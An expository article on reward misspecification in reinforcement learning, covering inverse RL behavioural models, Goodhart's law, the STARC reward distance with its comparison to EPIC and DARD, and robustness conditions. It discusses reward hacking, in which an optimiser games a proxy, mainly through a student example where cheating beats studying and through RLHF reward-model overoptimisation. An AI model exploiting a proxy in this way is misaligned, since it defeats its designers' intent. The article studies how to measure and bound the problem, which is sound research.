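# Reward distance as a tool for analysing misspecification and Goodhart effects

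## Reward functions, policies and models of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a designer describes a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to what an agent does. An algorithm then searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Reward functions for complex tasks are hard to write by hand, so researchers often try to infer them from what people do, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With either method, the reward the agent pursues will rarely match the intended reward exactly.

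IRL needs an assumption about how a person's preferences turn into actions, and any assumption simple enough to compute with is partly false. This raises the question of how false it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. A separate question is when an agent with a roughly correct reward starts to do harm by pursuing it further.

Neither question has a definite answer until we define what it means for two rewards to be close. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a slight error in the model of behaviour can produce a large error in the reward, which requires a way to measure the error in the reward. Any rule that a reward is safe to pursue if it is near enough to the right one also requires such a measure. A reward matters because of the behaviour it favours, so a useful measure compares how two rewards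 rank the things an agent could do. The STARC distance, which Skalse and several co-authors developed, is one such measure.

### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

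For example, a cleaning robot might have two states, the dock and the room, and two actions, stay and move. Moving takes it to the other state. It starts in the dock and receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it stays in the room, where it cleans, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

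J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A robot that leaves the dock at once and then stays in the room has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. One that never leaves the dock has a return of 0. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move, its return is 2.25. The ranking of all policies by return is called the policy ordering of the reward.

Regret is the return lost by using one policy instead of a better one. The coin-tossing robot has a regret of 6.75 against the best policy. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the regret by ten, so the raw figure means little by itself. Skalse therefore divides regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. Here that gap is 9, so the robot's regret is three quarters of the maximum possible.

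The reward in the formula may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. In a fixed environment this dependence is unnecessary, because averaging over the possible next states gives a reward R(s, a) that leaves every policy's return unchanged. But the average depends on τ, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages in another. The theory also makes the simplifying assumptions that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state and always sees which one it is in, and that there is only one agent.

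### Occupancy measures

Return depends on a policy in a tangled way, because a change to what the robot does in the dock alters how often it faces a choice in the room. A change of variables removes the tangle. The occupancy measure of a policy is a vector η with one entry for each pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Each entry of η is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. If we write R as a vector of the same length, the return is the dot product J(π) = η · R, so the policy affects the return only through η and the reward function affects it only through R. The numbers for the robot are as follows.

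| Policy | Dock, stay | Dock, move | Room, stay | Room, move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the dock, then stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Always move | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The four entries in each row sum to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total discount weight of all time steps. Only staying in the room earns reward, so each return equals the entry for that pair.

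Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give the exact condition, which must hold for every state s:

Σₐ η(s, a) = μ₀(s) + γ Σ η(s′, a′) τ(s | s′, a′)

The second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. A policy can be recovered from any non-negative vector η that satisfies this condition, because π(a | s) is η(s, a) divided by the sum of the entries for s. If that sum is zero, the policy never visits s and can behave in any way there.

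The condition gives |S| linear equations in |S||A| unknowns, so the solutions form a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The solutions with no negative entries form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides, within that space.

Suppose there is one state, in which a student decides every week whether to study, cheat or idle, again with γ = 0.9. The occupancy measure is ten times the student's three probabilities, so the polytope is a triangle with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). It has 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 dimensions, although it lies in three-dimensional space. Given a reward, return rises steadily in one direction across the triangle, so the best policy is at a corner, or anywhere along an edge if two actions tie for best. Adding 5 to the reward of all three actions adds 50 to every return but doesn't change the policy ordering, because only the part of the reward vector parallel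 to the triangle affects the ordering.

The robot's polytope is also a triangle, but in a four-dimensional space. Its corners are the first three rows of the table. A fourth deterministic policy (one that never randomises) stays in the dock and would move if it were in the room. It never gets to the room, so it has the same occupancy measure as always staying. The coin-tosser lies inside the triangle, as a mixture of the three corners with weights of 0.275, 0.25 and 0.475.

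*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the polytope always consists of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies and all mixtures of them. Given a policy that randomises, we can pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one also uses, and subtract the largest multiple of its occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one more entry becomes zero, so the remainder, after rescaling, is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises less. Repeating this step eventually leaves a deterministic policy, so the original occupancy measure is a mixture of those of deterministic policies.

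Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, and some deterministic policy is always among the best. This does not make large problems easy. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions already has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward from a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem formally in 2000 with two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and finding a reward with which to train a capable agent (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The purpose affects how much an error matters. As Skalse points out, an engineer who only wants to imitate a skilled driver can accept a reward that the driver never had, provided the imitation works. The same error is a problem if the aim is to learn what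 a person actually prefers.

An observer sees a policy π that arose from an unknown reward R under some τ, μ₀ and γ, and must find a reward as similar to R as possible. Skalse mostly assumes that the observer has unlimited data, which sets aside the separate problem of learning from a few demonstrations.

To infer R from π, the observer needs a behavioural model, which maps each reward function to the policy an agent with that reward would follow. An IRL algorithm searches for a reward function whose predicted policy matches the observed one, and usually there are many. For example, a robot that goes straight to the room and stays there behaves optimally whether cleaning earns 1 or 100.

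Three behavioural models dominate the field, and Skalse and Abate (2024) treat them as standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them use the optimal Q-function, Q⋆(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the dock, the robot's Q⋆ is 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying, because staying delays the cleaning by a step. In the room, it is 10 for staying and 8.1 for moving.

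The simplest model is optimality. The agent gives positive probability only to actions that maximise Q⋆:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q⋆(s, a′)

People make mistakes, so many algorithms use Boltzmann rationality instead, under which better actions are merely more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′))

The parameter β is positive. The policy is almost random when β is near zero and approaches optimality as β grows. The literature often calls β a temperature, although it works the other way round from temperature in physics. At β = 1, the robot leaves the dock with a probability of 71% at each step, and once in the room it stays with a probability of 87%.

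The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, treats randomness as part of the agent's goal. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α > 0 sets how much it counts. The solution again has an exponential form, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q⋆:

π(a | s) = exp(Qα(s, a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Qα(s, a′)/α)

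Qα(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σₐ′ exp(Qα(s′, a′)/α) ]

At α = 1 the robot's two probabilities are 67% and 84%, a little lower than before. Q⋆ is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the soft version includes the effect of later random choices and the entropy bonus for them. With only one state, as in the student's case, the two models are identical when β = 1/α.

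Skalse and Abate defend the entropy term as a rough model of limited rationality. In their example, a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. The second route saves time only if the traveller makes every connection, so someone who expects to make occasional mistakes may sensibly take the direct train.

None of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural science evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially and are often sensitive to risk, whereas the standard models assume risk neutrality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that even work on more realistic models has assumed a fixed policy, which fits poorly with a person who is still learning the task.

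Other errors arise when the observer is wrong about what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of healthcare, where a clinician may have acted on observations that were never recorded. The decision then looks poor, and standard IRL may learn a misleading reward from it. Limited attention causes a similar problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driving task with patches of ice, in which the standard model could add a bonus for driving over them. Such a model can mistake a driver's failure to notice the ice for a preference for driving over it.

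A behavioural model is misspecified when it differs from the one that produced the data, and on this evidence practically every model of a person is misspecified. Learning the model from the same behaviour as the reward does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate report a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that inferring both at once, with a bias towards jointly simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions.

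### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

The reward that an algorithm optimises, whether it comes from IRL or a designer's guess, is best regarded as a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward that somebody wants.

Goodhart's law is an informal principle about such stand-ins. It originated in the economist Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy and is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exams, which track knowledge well enough until students have a strong reason to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that true return will first rise and later fall as the proxy is optimised. The student with three options shows how this can happen. Let the proxy be the exam mark, worth 1 for cheating, 0.9 for studying and 0 for idling, and let the true reward be 1 for studying and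 0 for the rest. Suppose that the student is Boltzmann-rational about marks, so that β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly the policy has been optimised for the proxy. At β = 0 the student studies a third of the time. This share rises to 42% at β ≈ 2.2, as studying and cheating both replace idling, and then falls towards zero as cheating replaces studying. A fall after an initial rise is called a Goodhart drop, and in larger environments the geometry of the occupancy polytope's boundaries causes it. The law does not determine where the turning point lies or whether a particular proxy has one. If cheating earned a mark of 0.8, for example, the student would study more with every increase in β.

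## How to measure the distance between two reward functions

A reward function is a list of numbers, so two of them can be compared by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, but this distance doesn't reflect how they rank policies. Let R be the cleaning robot's reward of 1 for staying in the room. R and 100R are 99 apart, even though they rank all policies in the same order. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.02 apart but rank the policies in opposite orders, so an agent trained on the first would clean and an agent trained on the second would avoid cleaning.

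A better distance must be unaffected by any change to a reward that preserves the ordering of policies. Defining such a distance requires a complete list of these changes.

### Changes that preserve the policy ordering

Multiplying a reward by a positive number is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards, the γΦ(s′) added at each step cancels with the Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

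For example, let Φ be 5 in the room and 0 in the dock. The robot now earns 4.5 for leaving the dock, 0.5 for staying in the room and −5 for going back. Leaving and then staying still has a return of 4.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 9, and the coin-tossing robot still gets 2.25, even though the new reward looks like a reward for leaving the dock.

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping the average reward of each state and action fixed. Suppose the robot's motor sticks, and an attempt to move succeeds only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt is then equivalent to a reward of 1.25 for every success, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Transitions that never happen don't affect the average, so S′-redistribution can give them any reward.

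*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

The proof uses the polytope of occupancy measures, on which return is a linear function. Two linear functions rank the polytope's points identically only if J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a and some b. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping accounts for b. It remains to show that rewards giving every policy the same return differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution and leaves each reward as a vector with |S||A| entries. The occupancy measures span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 dimensions, so the reward vectors with the same returns as a given one form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping with potentials that average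 zero over the starting states leaves all returns unchanged and also supplies |S| − 1 dimensions, so it accounts for all the remaining differences.

The theorem holds for one particular discount rate and one particular transition function. The starting distribution matters less, because Skalse notes that if two rewards rank policies the same way for one starting distribution, they do so for all of them, provided the agent can reach every state.

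### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) turns this theorem into a family of distances. Each distance first standardises both rewards, so that none of the three changes can affect the result, and then measures how far apart the standardised rewards are.

Canonicalisation comes first. It replaces a reward by one fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution, using a linear map. One such map, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), is

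c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy. Any policy will do. Shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel, and the average over S′ removes redistribution. Another option is to pick the representative with the smallest Euclidean length. The table applies both to the robot, using "always stay" as the fixed policy for VAL.

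| Version of the robot's reward | Dock, stay | Dock, move | Room, stay | Room, move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped, with Φ = 5 in the room | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 6.75 |
| VAL representative | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 13.45 |
| Smallest representative | −0.25 | −0.22 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0.87 |

All four rows rank the robot's policies in the same order. VAL maps every row to the third row, and the other method maps every row to the fourth.

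We then divide the representative by its length, which removes positive scaling. A trivial reward, under which all policies have the same return, has a representative of zero, which we leave at zero. Finally, we take the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the smallest representative and halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. "The STARC distance" below means this version, although other members of the family use other representatives and other measures of length.

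### From distance to angle

Two non-trivial rewards become two vectors of length 1, separated by some angle θ. The straight line between their tips is the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of length 1. Cutting the triangle in half shows that the base is 2 sin(θ/2) long, so after halving

d = sin(θ/2)

and, in the other direction, θ = 2 arcsin d.

| Angle θ | 10° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
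| STARC distance d | 0.087 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |

A distance of 1 means the two rewards rank policies in exactly opposite orders. For the student who can study, cheat or idle, canonicalisation subtracts the average from each reward. The exam mark (0.9, 1, 0) becomes (0.27, 0.37, −0.63), and the true reward (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The angle between the two canonicalised vectors is 65° and the distance is 0.54.

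Skalse and Abate's formula gives a distance of 0.5 for rewards at 60° to each other and 0.707 for orthogonal rewards. Their sensitivity paper nonetheless calls 0.5 very large, on the grounds that the rewards are then nearly orthogonal. (A trivial reward is also exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial one, but that distance doesn't correspond to an angle.) An angle of 60° is still a large error, but rewards at that angle agree noticeably more than two unrelated rewards do. This matters for several of the paper's results, which use 0.5 as their threshold.

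The projected angle is the angle between two rewards after projecting them onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. It is computed from vectors with one entry for each state and action, while the STARC angle uses longer vectors with one entry for each state, action and next state. If transitions are deterministic, each action in a given state has only one possible next state, and the smallest representative gives every impossible transition a reward of zero. The extra entries then don't affect the angle, so the two angles are equal.

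With random transitions, the STARC angle and the projected angle can differ. If an action has only one possible outcome, the shortest reward vector that gives it an average reward of 1 has a single entry of 1, so its length is 1. If the action has two equally likely outcomes, the shortest vector with the same average has two entries of 1, so its length is √2. Actions with uncertain outcomes therefore weigh more in the STARC angle than in the projected angle. The two angles still agree up to constant factors, because an invertible linear map connects them, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such a map can shrink angles only by a bounded factor.

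### How much true return a proxy can cost

The projected angle limits the damage a proxy can do. Let r₁ and r₂ be the projections of the true reward and the proxy, θ the angle between them, and η₁ and η₂ the occupancy measures of two policies π₁ and π₂. Suppose we move from π₁ to π₂, and π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under the proxy.

Write v = η₁ − η₂. The true return lost is r₁ · v, which equals |r₁||v| cos φ, where φ is the angle between r₁ and v. By assumption r₂ · v is zero or negative, so r₂ and v are at least 90° apart. But we can turn from r₂ to v by way of r₁, through θ and then φ, so θ + φ must be at least 90°. It follows that cos φ is at most sin θ, and for θ up to 90°

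J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ sin θ · |r₁| · |η₁ − η₂|

At 10°, the loss is at most 17% of the loss from an equally long move directly against the true reward. At 60° the limit is 87%, so the inequality is a strong guarantee only for small angles. In the student's case, going from always studying to always cheating is a move of length 14.1, and |r₁| is 0.82. The inequality limits the loss to 10.5, and the actual loss is 10. The same geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy.

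Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a good reward distance should have. A distance d is sound if some constant U exists such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

So a small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is a small fraction of the range of true returns. Every STARC metric is sound. This follows from the inequality above because the polytope has bounded diameter, |r₁| is at most a constant times the range of returns, and sin θ is at most a constant times d.

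A distance is complete if the guarantee also runs the other way. For some positive constant L and any two rewards, there must be a pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) for which the loss is at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires two trivial rewards to have a distance of zero. Without completeness, a large distance could be a false alarm. STARC metrics are complete because the polytope always contains a small ball. The ball's surface has two opposite points with equal proxy return whose true returns differ by sin θ times |r₁| times the ball's diameter.

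For the student, the ball is a circle inside the triangle. Under one of the two policies, the student studies 64% of the time, cheats 6% and idles 30%. Under the other, the student studies 3% of the time, cheats 61% and idles 36%. Both policies have the same expected marks, but their true returns are 6.4 and 0.3.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete are equivalent, meaning that each always lies between two fixed multiples of the other. The worst-case regret is at least a multiple of the first distance and at most a multiple of the second, so the first is at most a fixed multiple of the second. Swapping the two distances gives the other bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure reward distance.

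Two equivalent distances may still disagree about which of two proxies is better, because the multiples relating them depend on the environment and need not be close to 1. The result also depends on defining regret by the worst pair of policies anywhere in the polytope. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

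### EPIC and DARD

STARC had two predecessors. Adam Gleave, who is also a co-author of the STARC paper, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) with several colleagues in 2020. EPIC canonicalises a reward with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. This removes potential shaping. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over random transitions. Since ρ is the cosine of an angle, this is sin(θ/2) again. The important difference from STARC is that EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution.

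The omission makes EPIC unsound. For example, we can add 1,000 to both the robot's reward R and its opposite −R for a transition that never occurs, such as staying in the dock and ending up in the room. The two rewards still order policies in opposite ways, so their STARC distance is 1. But the 1,000 dominates both vectors, so the EPIC distance between the rewards is about 0.001.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless describes EPIC as an upper bound on the difference in performance. This is correct in a weaker sense, because EPIC limits regret relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, as Skalse and colleagues confirm with a more general version of the original bound. But in the example those numbers are very large and the range of achievable returns is only 9, so the bound still allows the robot to get the lowest achievable return.

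EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose that one reward function rewards a certain action, giving 1 if it leads to one state and 0.1 if it leads to another, and that a second reward function swaps these amounts. Both favour taking that action as often as possible, whatever the transition probabilities, but the EPIC distance between them is positive. Skalse and Abate add that S′-redistribution alone, applied to any reward, can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is as close to 1 as we like.

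It is fair for EPIC to keep track of impossible transitions, because it is meant to work without knowledge of the environment, and a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. This reason doesn't apply to the last example, where the two rewards are equivalent in every environment.

In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses the transition function to replace some of EPIC's random next states with states that the environment would produce. But like EPIC, it aims to remove only shaping. One term in its formula also pairs a state reached from s with a state reached from s′, and a transition between them may be impossible.

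Skalse and colleagues use this to show that DARD is not complete. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does. Both reward functions are zero on every possible transition, so all policies are equal under both. On the impossible transitions, one function rewards the first action and the other rewards the second, which makes the DARD distance positive. DARD isn't sound either, as the robot example used against EPIC shows. If we add a large enough number to both R and −R for the impossible transition, that number dominates DARD's canonical form too. The DARD distance is then close to zero, although R and −R rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate likewise describe DARD as neither sound nor complete.

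### A comparison on random environments

These failures come from rewards designed to cause them, so they don't show how well the distances work on ordinary rewards. To test this, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Random rewards are almost always close to orthogonal, so the team also took 16 steps along the line between the two rewards in each pair, which gave some small distances.

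For every pair of rewards, they calculated the regret of using the best policy for one when the other was the true reward, in both directions, then divided by the range of returns and averaged. They then calculated how well each of 223 measures correlated with this regret. The table gives some of the correlations for measures that use the same norm (the rule for measuring length) to normalise and to take the distance. The weighted norm counts each transition according to its probability, and the L1 norm adds absolute values instead of squares.

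| Canonicalisation | Euclidean norm | Weighted Euclidean norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC clearly does better than EPIC and DARD with the Euclidean norm, which those two originally used. The VAL canonicalisation also beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Normalising was just as important, since VAL with the Euclidean distance but no normalisation scored only 0.146.

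The set-up favoured STARC, however. The team drew a random reward for every combination of state, action and next state, but only about five of the 32 next states had any real chance of following a given action. Most of the values in each reward therefore did not affect behaviour, and of the four methods, only VAL ignores them completely. The weighted norm also ignores them, and using it closes about half of the gap. The best of the 223 measures, at 0.876, was not a STARC metric. It removed only potential shaping, but it measured distance with a weighted norm. Hand-written rewards may have fewer arbitrary values on impossible transitions, in which case EPIC would probably do better than it did here.

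The experiment also provides little basis for choosing among the metrics in the STARC family. Normalised versions of VAL scored from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, although all are equivalent in theory. The smallest representative, on which the theoretical results in the sensitivity paper rely, was too computationally demanding to include.

### Dependence on the transition dynamics

STARC depends on the transition function, which is often unknown, but Skalse and colleagues argue that VAL needs only sampled transitions and an estimate of V, both available wherever reinforcement learning is possible. If the agent will work in a different environment from the one where it learned the reward, they recommend using the new environment's transitions.

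This answers the objection as far as computing the distance goes, although sampling estimates have errors. It is less convincing when nobody can sample the new environment in advance, for example because the agent has only run in a simulator. But a distance that ignored the dynamics would not solve the problem, because the policy ordering depends on them. While the robot's motor sticks, a reward of 1.25 for each successful move is equivalent to a reward of 1 per attempt. After a repair, the same reward is worth 1.25 per attempt, and the robot may prefer moving to something it used to rank higher. Skalse and colleagues describe STARC-like distances that don't use the transition function, but these have weaker guarantees.

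### Measures from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have mostly looked for measures that suit a particular purpose or need less data. EPIC's canonical form requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines how to compare rewards when transitions are sparse.

Other measures are designed to require less than agreement on the whole policy ordering. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a best-response distance, which is the true reward lost by acting optimally for the estimated reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses several distances for different purposes, one of which is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. It requires them only to be premetrics, meaning that they are never negative and are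 zero for identical rewards, so they need not be symmetric.

Such measures are adequate if the agent optimises the reward fully. Suppose that the student's marks were 1 for studying, 0.9 for cheating and 0 for idling. The best policy is to study all the time, as it is under the true reward, so the best-response distance is zero, but the STARC distance is 0.46. The difference matters if optimisation stops early or goes wrong. A student who switches from studying half the time and idling the rest to cheating all the time raises the marks from 5 to 9, while the true return falls from 5 to 0.

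*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how well its ranking of trajectories (individual runs through the environment) agrees with the true reward's ranking. This avoids training any policies, which takes a lot of computation in the environments it studies. But a ranking of trajectories carries less information than a ranking of policies. If three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward and 0, 9 and 10 under another, the two rewards rank the runs identically. But a policy that randomises evenly between the first and third runs has an expected return of 5 under both rewards, which is better than the middle run under the first reward and worse under the second.

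For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares learned reward models with a "gold" model that stands in for the true reward. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns a reward from people's judgements of its answers. The method first standardises both models so that rewards that order policies the same way count as equal. It then measures the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two distributions, on the scores for 2,000 held-out instructions. It compares whole distributions because average scores can hide disagreement among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. However, this distance cannot distinguish two models that give the same set of scores to different answers.

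## How wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward fails

Skalse and Abate first analysed misspecification in 2022, a year before the STARC distance existed, so they could only ask whether an inferred reward was equivalent to the true one. In their set-up, a demonstrator with true reward R follows the policy g(R), where g is the true behavioural model. The observer assumes a different model f and looks for a reward R̂ that explains the observed policy, so f(R̂) = g(R). The wrong model does no harm if R̂ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate considered two standards of equivalence, a strict one that requires both rewards to order policies the same way and a looser one that requires only the same optimal policies.

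Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong about the pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes and still work, provided the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. It works because the observer infers that the most frequent actions are the best ones. But a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy may not meet this condition. For example, such a demonstrator may usually take the direct train even though the route with several changes is optimal, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the direct train is optimal.

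Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of its weight α. The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard.

This analysis doesn't measure the size of the error in the inferred reward. In an example with one state and three actions, the true rewards are (1, 0, −1), and the demonstrator picks the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 takes the logarithms of these probabilities and adds a constant, which gives the rewards (2.08, 0, 0). These rewards identify the best action correctly but lose the difference between the other two, so the model passes the looser test and fails the strict one. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.26, since they are 30° apart. Other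 true rewards can give a larger error with this demonstrator, but it always stays below 0.5, because the inferred reward lies in the middle of all the rewards with the same best action, and these extend less than 60° to either side.

Skalse and Abate suggested replacing equivalence with a distance. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan had used a Euclidean distance in 2022, but it can be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate add in their 2024 sensitivity paper that the 2022 analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, whereas there are usually many.

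### Four conditions for robustness

The 2024 paper replaces equivalence with a distance d and a tolerance ε. It calls f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is also a policy that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition, which is the purpose of the definition, is that the reward the observer infers, R₁, must be close to the demonstrator's reward, R₂.

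The second condition requires the observer to do well when the assumed model is correct. It matters even though the data come from g, because without it a model could pass by luck. Suppose there are only four rewards, with R₁ close to R₂, R₃ close to R₄, and R₂ far from R₃.

| Reward | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | π₁ | π₁ |
| R₂ | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | π₃ | π₃ |

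R₂ and R₃ both lead to π₂ under f, so an observer who assumes f can't tell them apart. A demonstrator described by g never follows π₂, so the inferred reward is always close to the true one. Skalse and Abate don't want to count this as robustness, since it depends on g happening to avoid the ambiguity in f.

The third condition ensures that the observer never sees a policy that the assumed model rules out. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with positive probability, so no reward explains a demonstrator who never takes one of them. The response to such a demonstrator depends on the algorithm, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing action as very rare, in which case we could drop this condition.

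The fourth condition, f ≠ g, is there only so that a correct model doesn't count as misspecified. The 2024 conference paper gives a weaker condition, that f(R₁) ≠ g(R₂) for some pair of rewards, which almost any correct model also meets. The proofs use f ≠ g, and so does Skalse's longer treatment.

### Which errors a model tolerates

The main theorem covers models that give two rewards the same policy only if the distance between those rewards is zero. Such a model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when f ≠ g and

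g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that moves every reward by a distance of at most ε.

To prove this, suppose first that such a t exists and that the observer infers R̂ from the policy g(R). Then f(R̂) = f(t(R)), so R̂ and t(R) are at distance zero. Since t(R) is within ε of R, so is R̂, by the triangle inequality. The second condition holds because rewards with the same policy under f are at distance zero, and the third holds because f produces the policy g(R) from the reward t(R).

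Suppose instead that f is ε-robust to misspecification with g. Then f can produce every policy that g can, so for each reward R we can choose a reward t(R) with f(t(R)) = g(R). The observer could have inferred t(R) from the demonstrator's behaviour, so t(R) must be within ε of R, and t is the transformation we need.

The Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models both meet the theorem's assumption. Under either model, two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and such rewards have distance zero. The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore ε-robust to a demonstrator exactly when the demonstrator always behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent with a reward within ε of the true one. The same holds for the causal entropy model, so under both models the only tolerable errors about behaviour are those equivalent to a small error in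 the reward.

We can test any suspected error in the model of behaviour by calculating what the demonstrator would do, finding the reward that explains that behaviour under the assumed model, and measuring how far that reward is from the true one. The demonstrator who picks the best of three actions 80% of the time passes this test at ε = 0.5.

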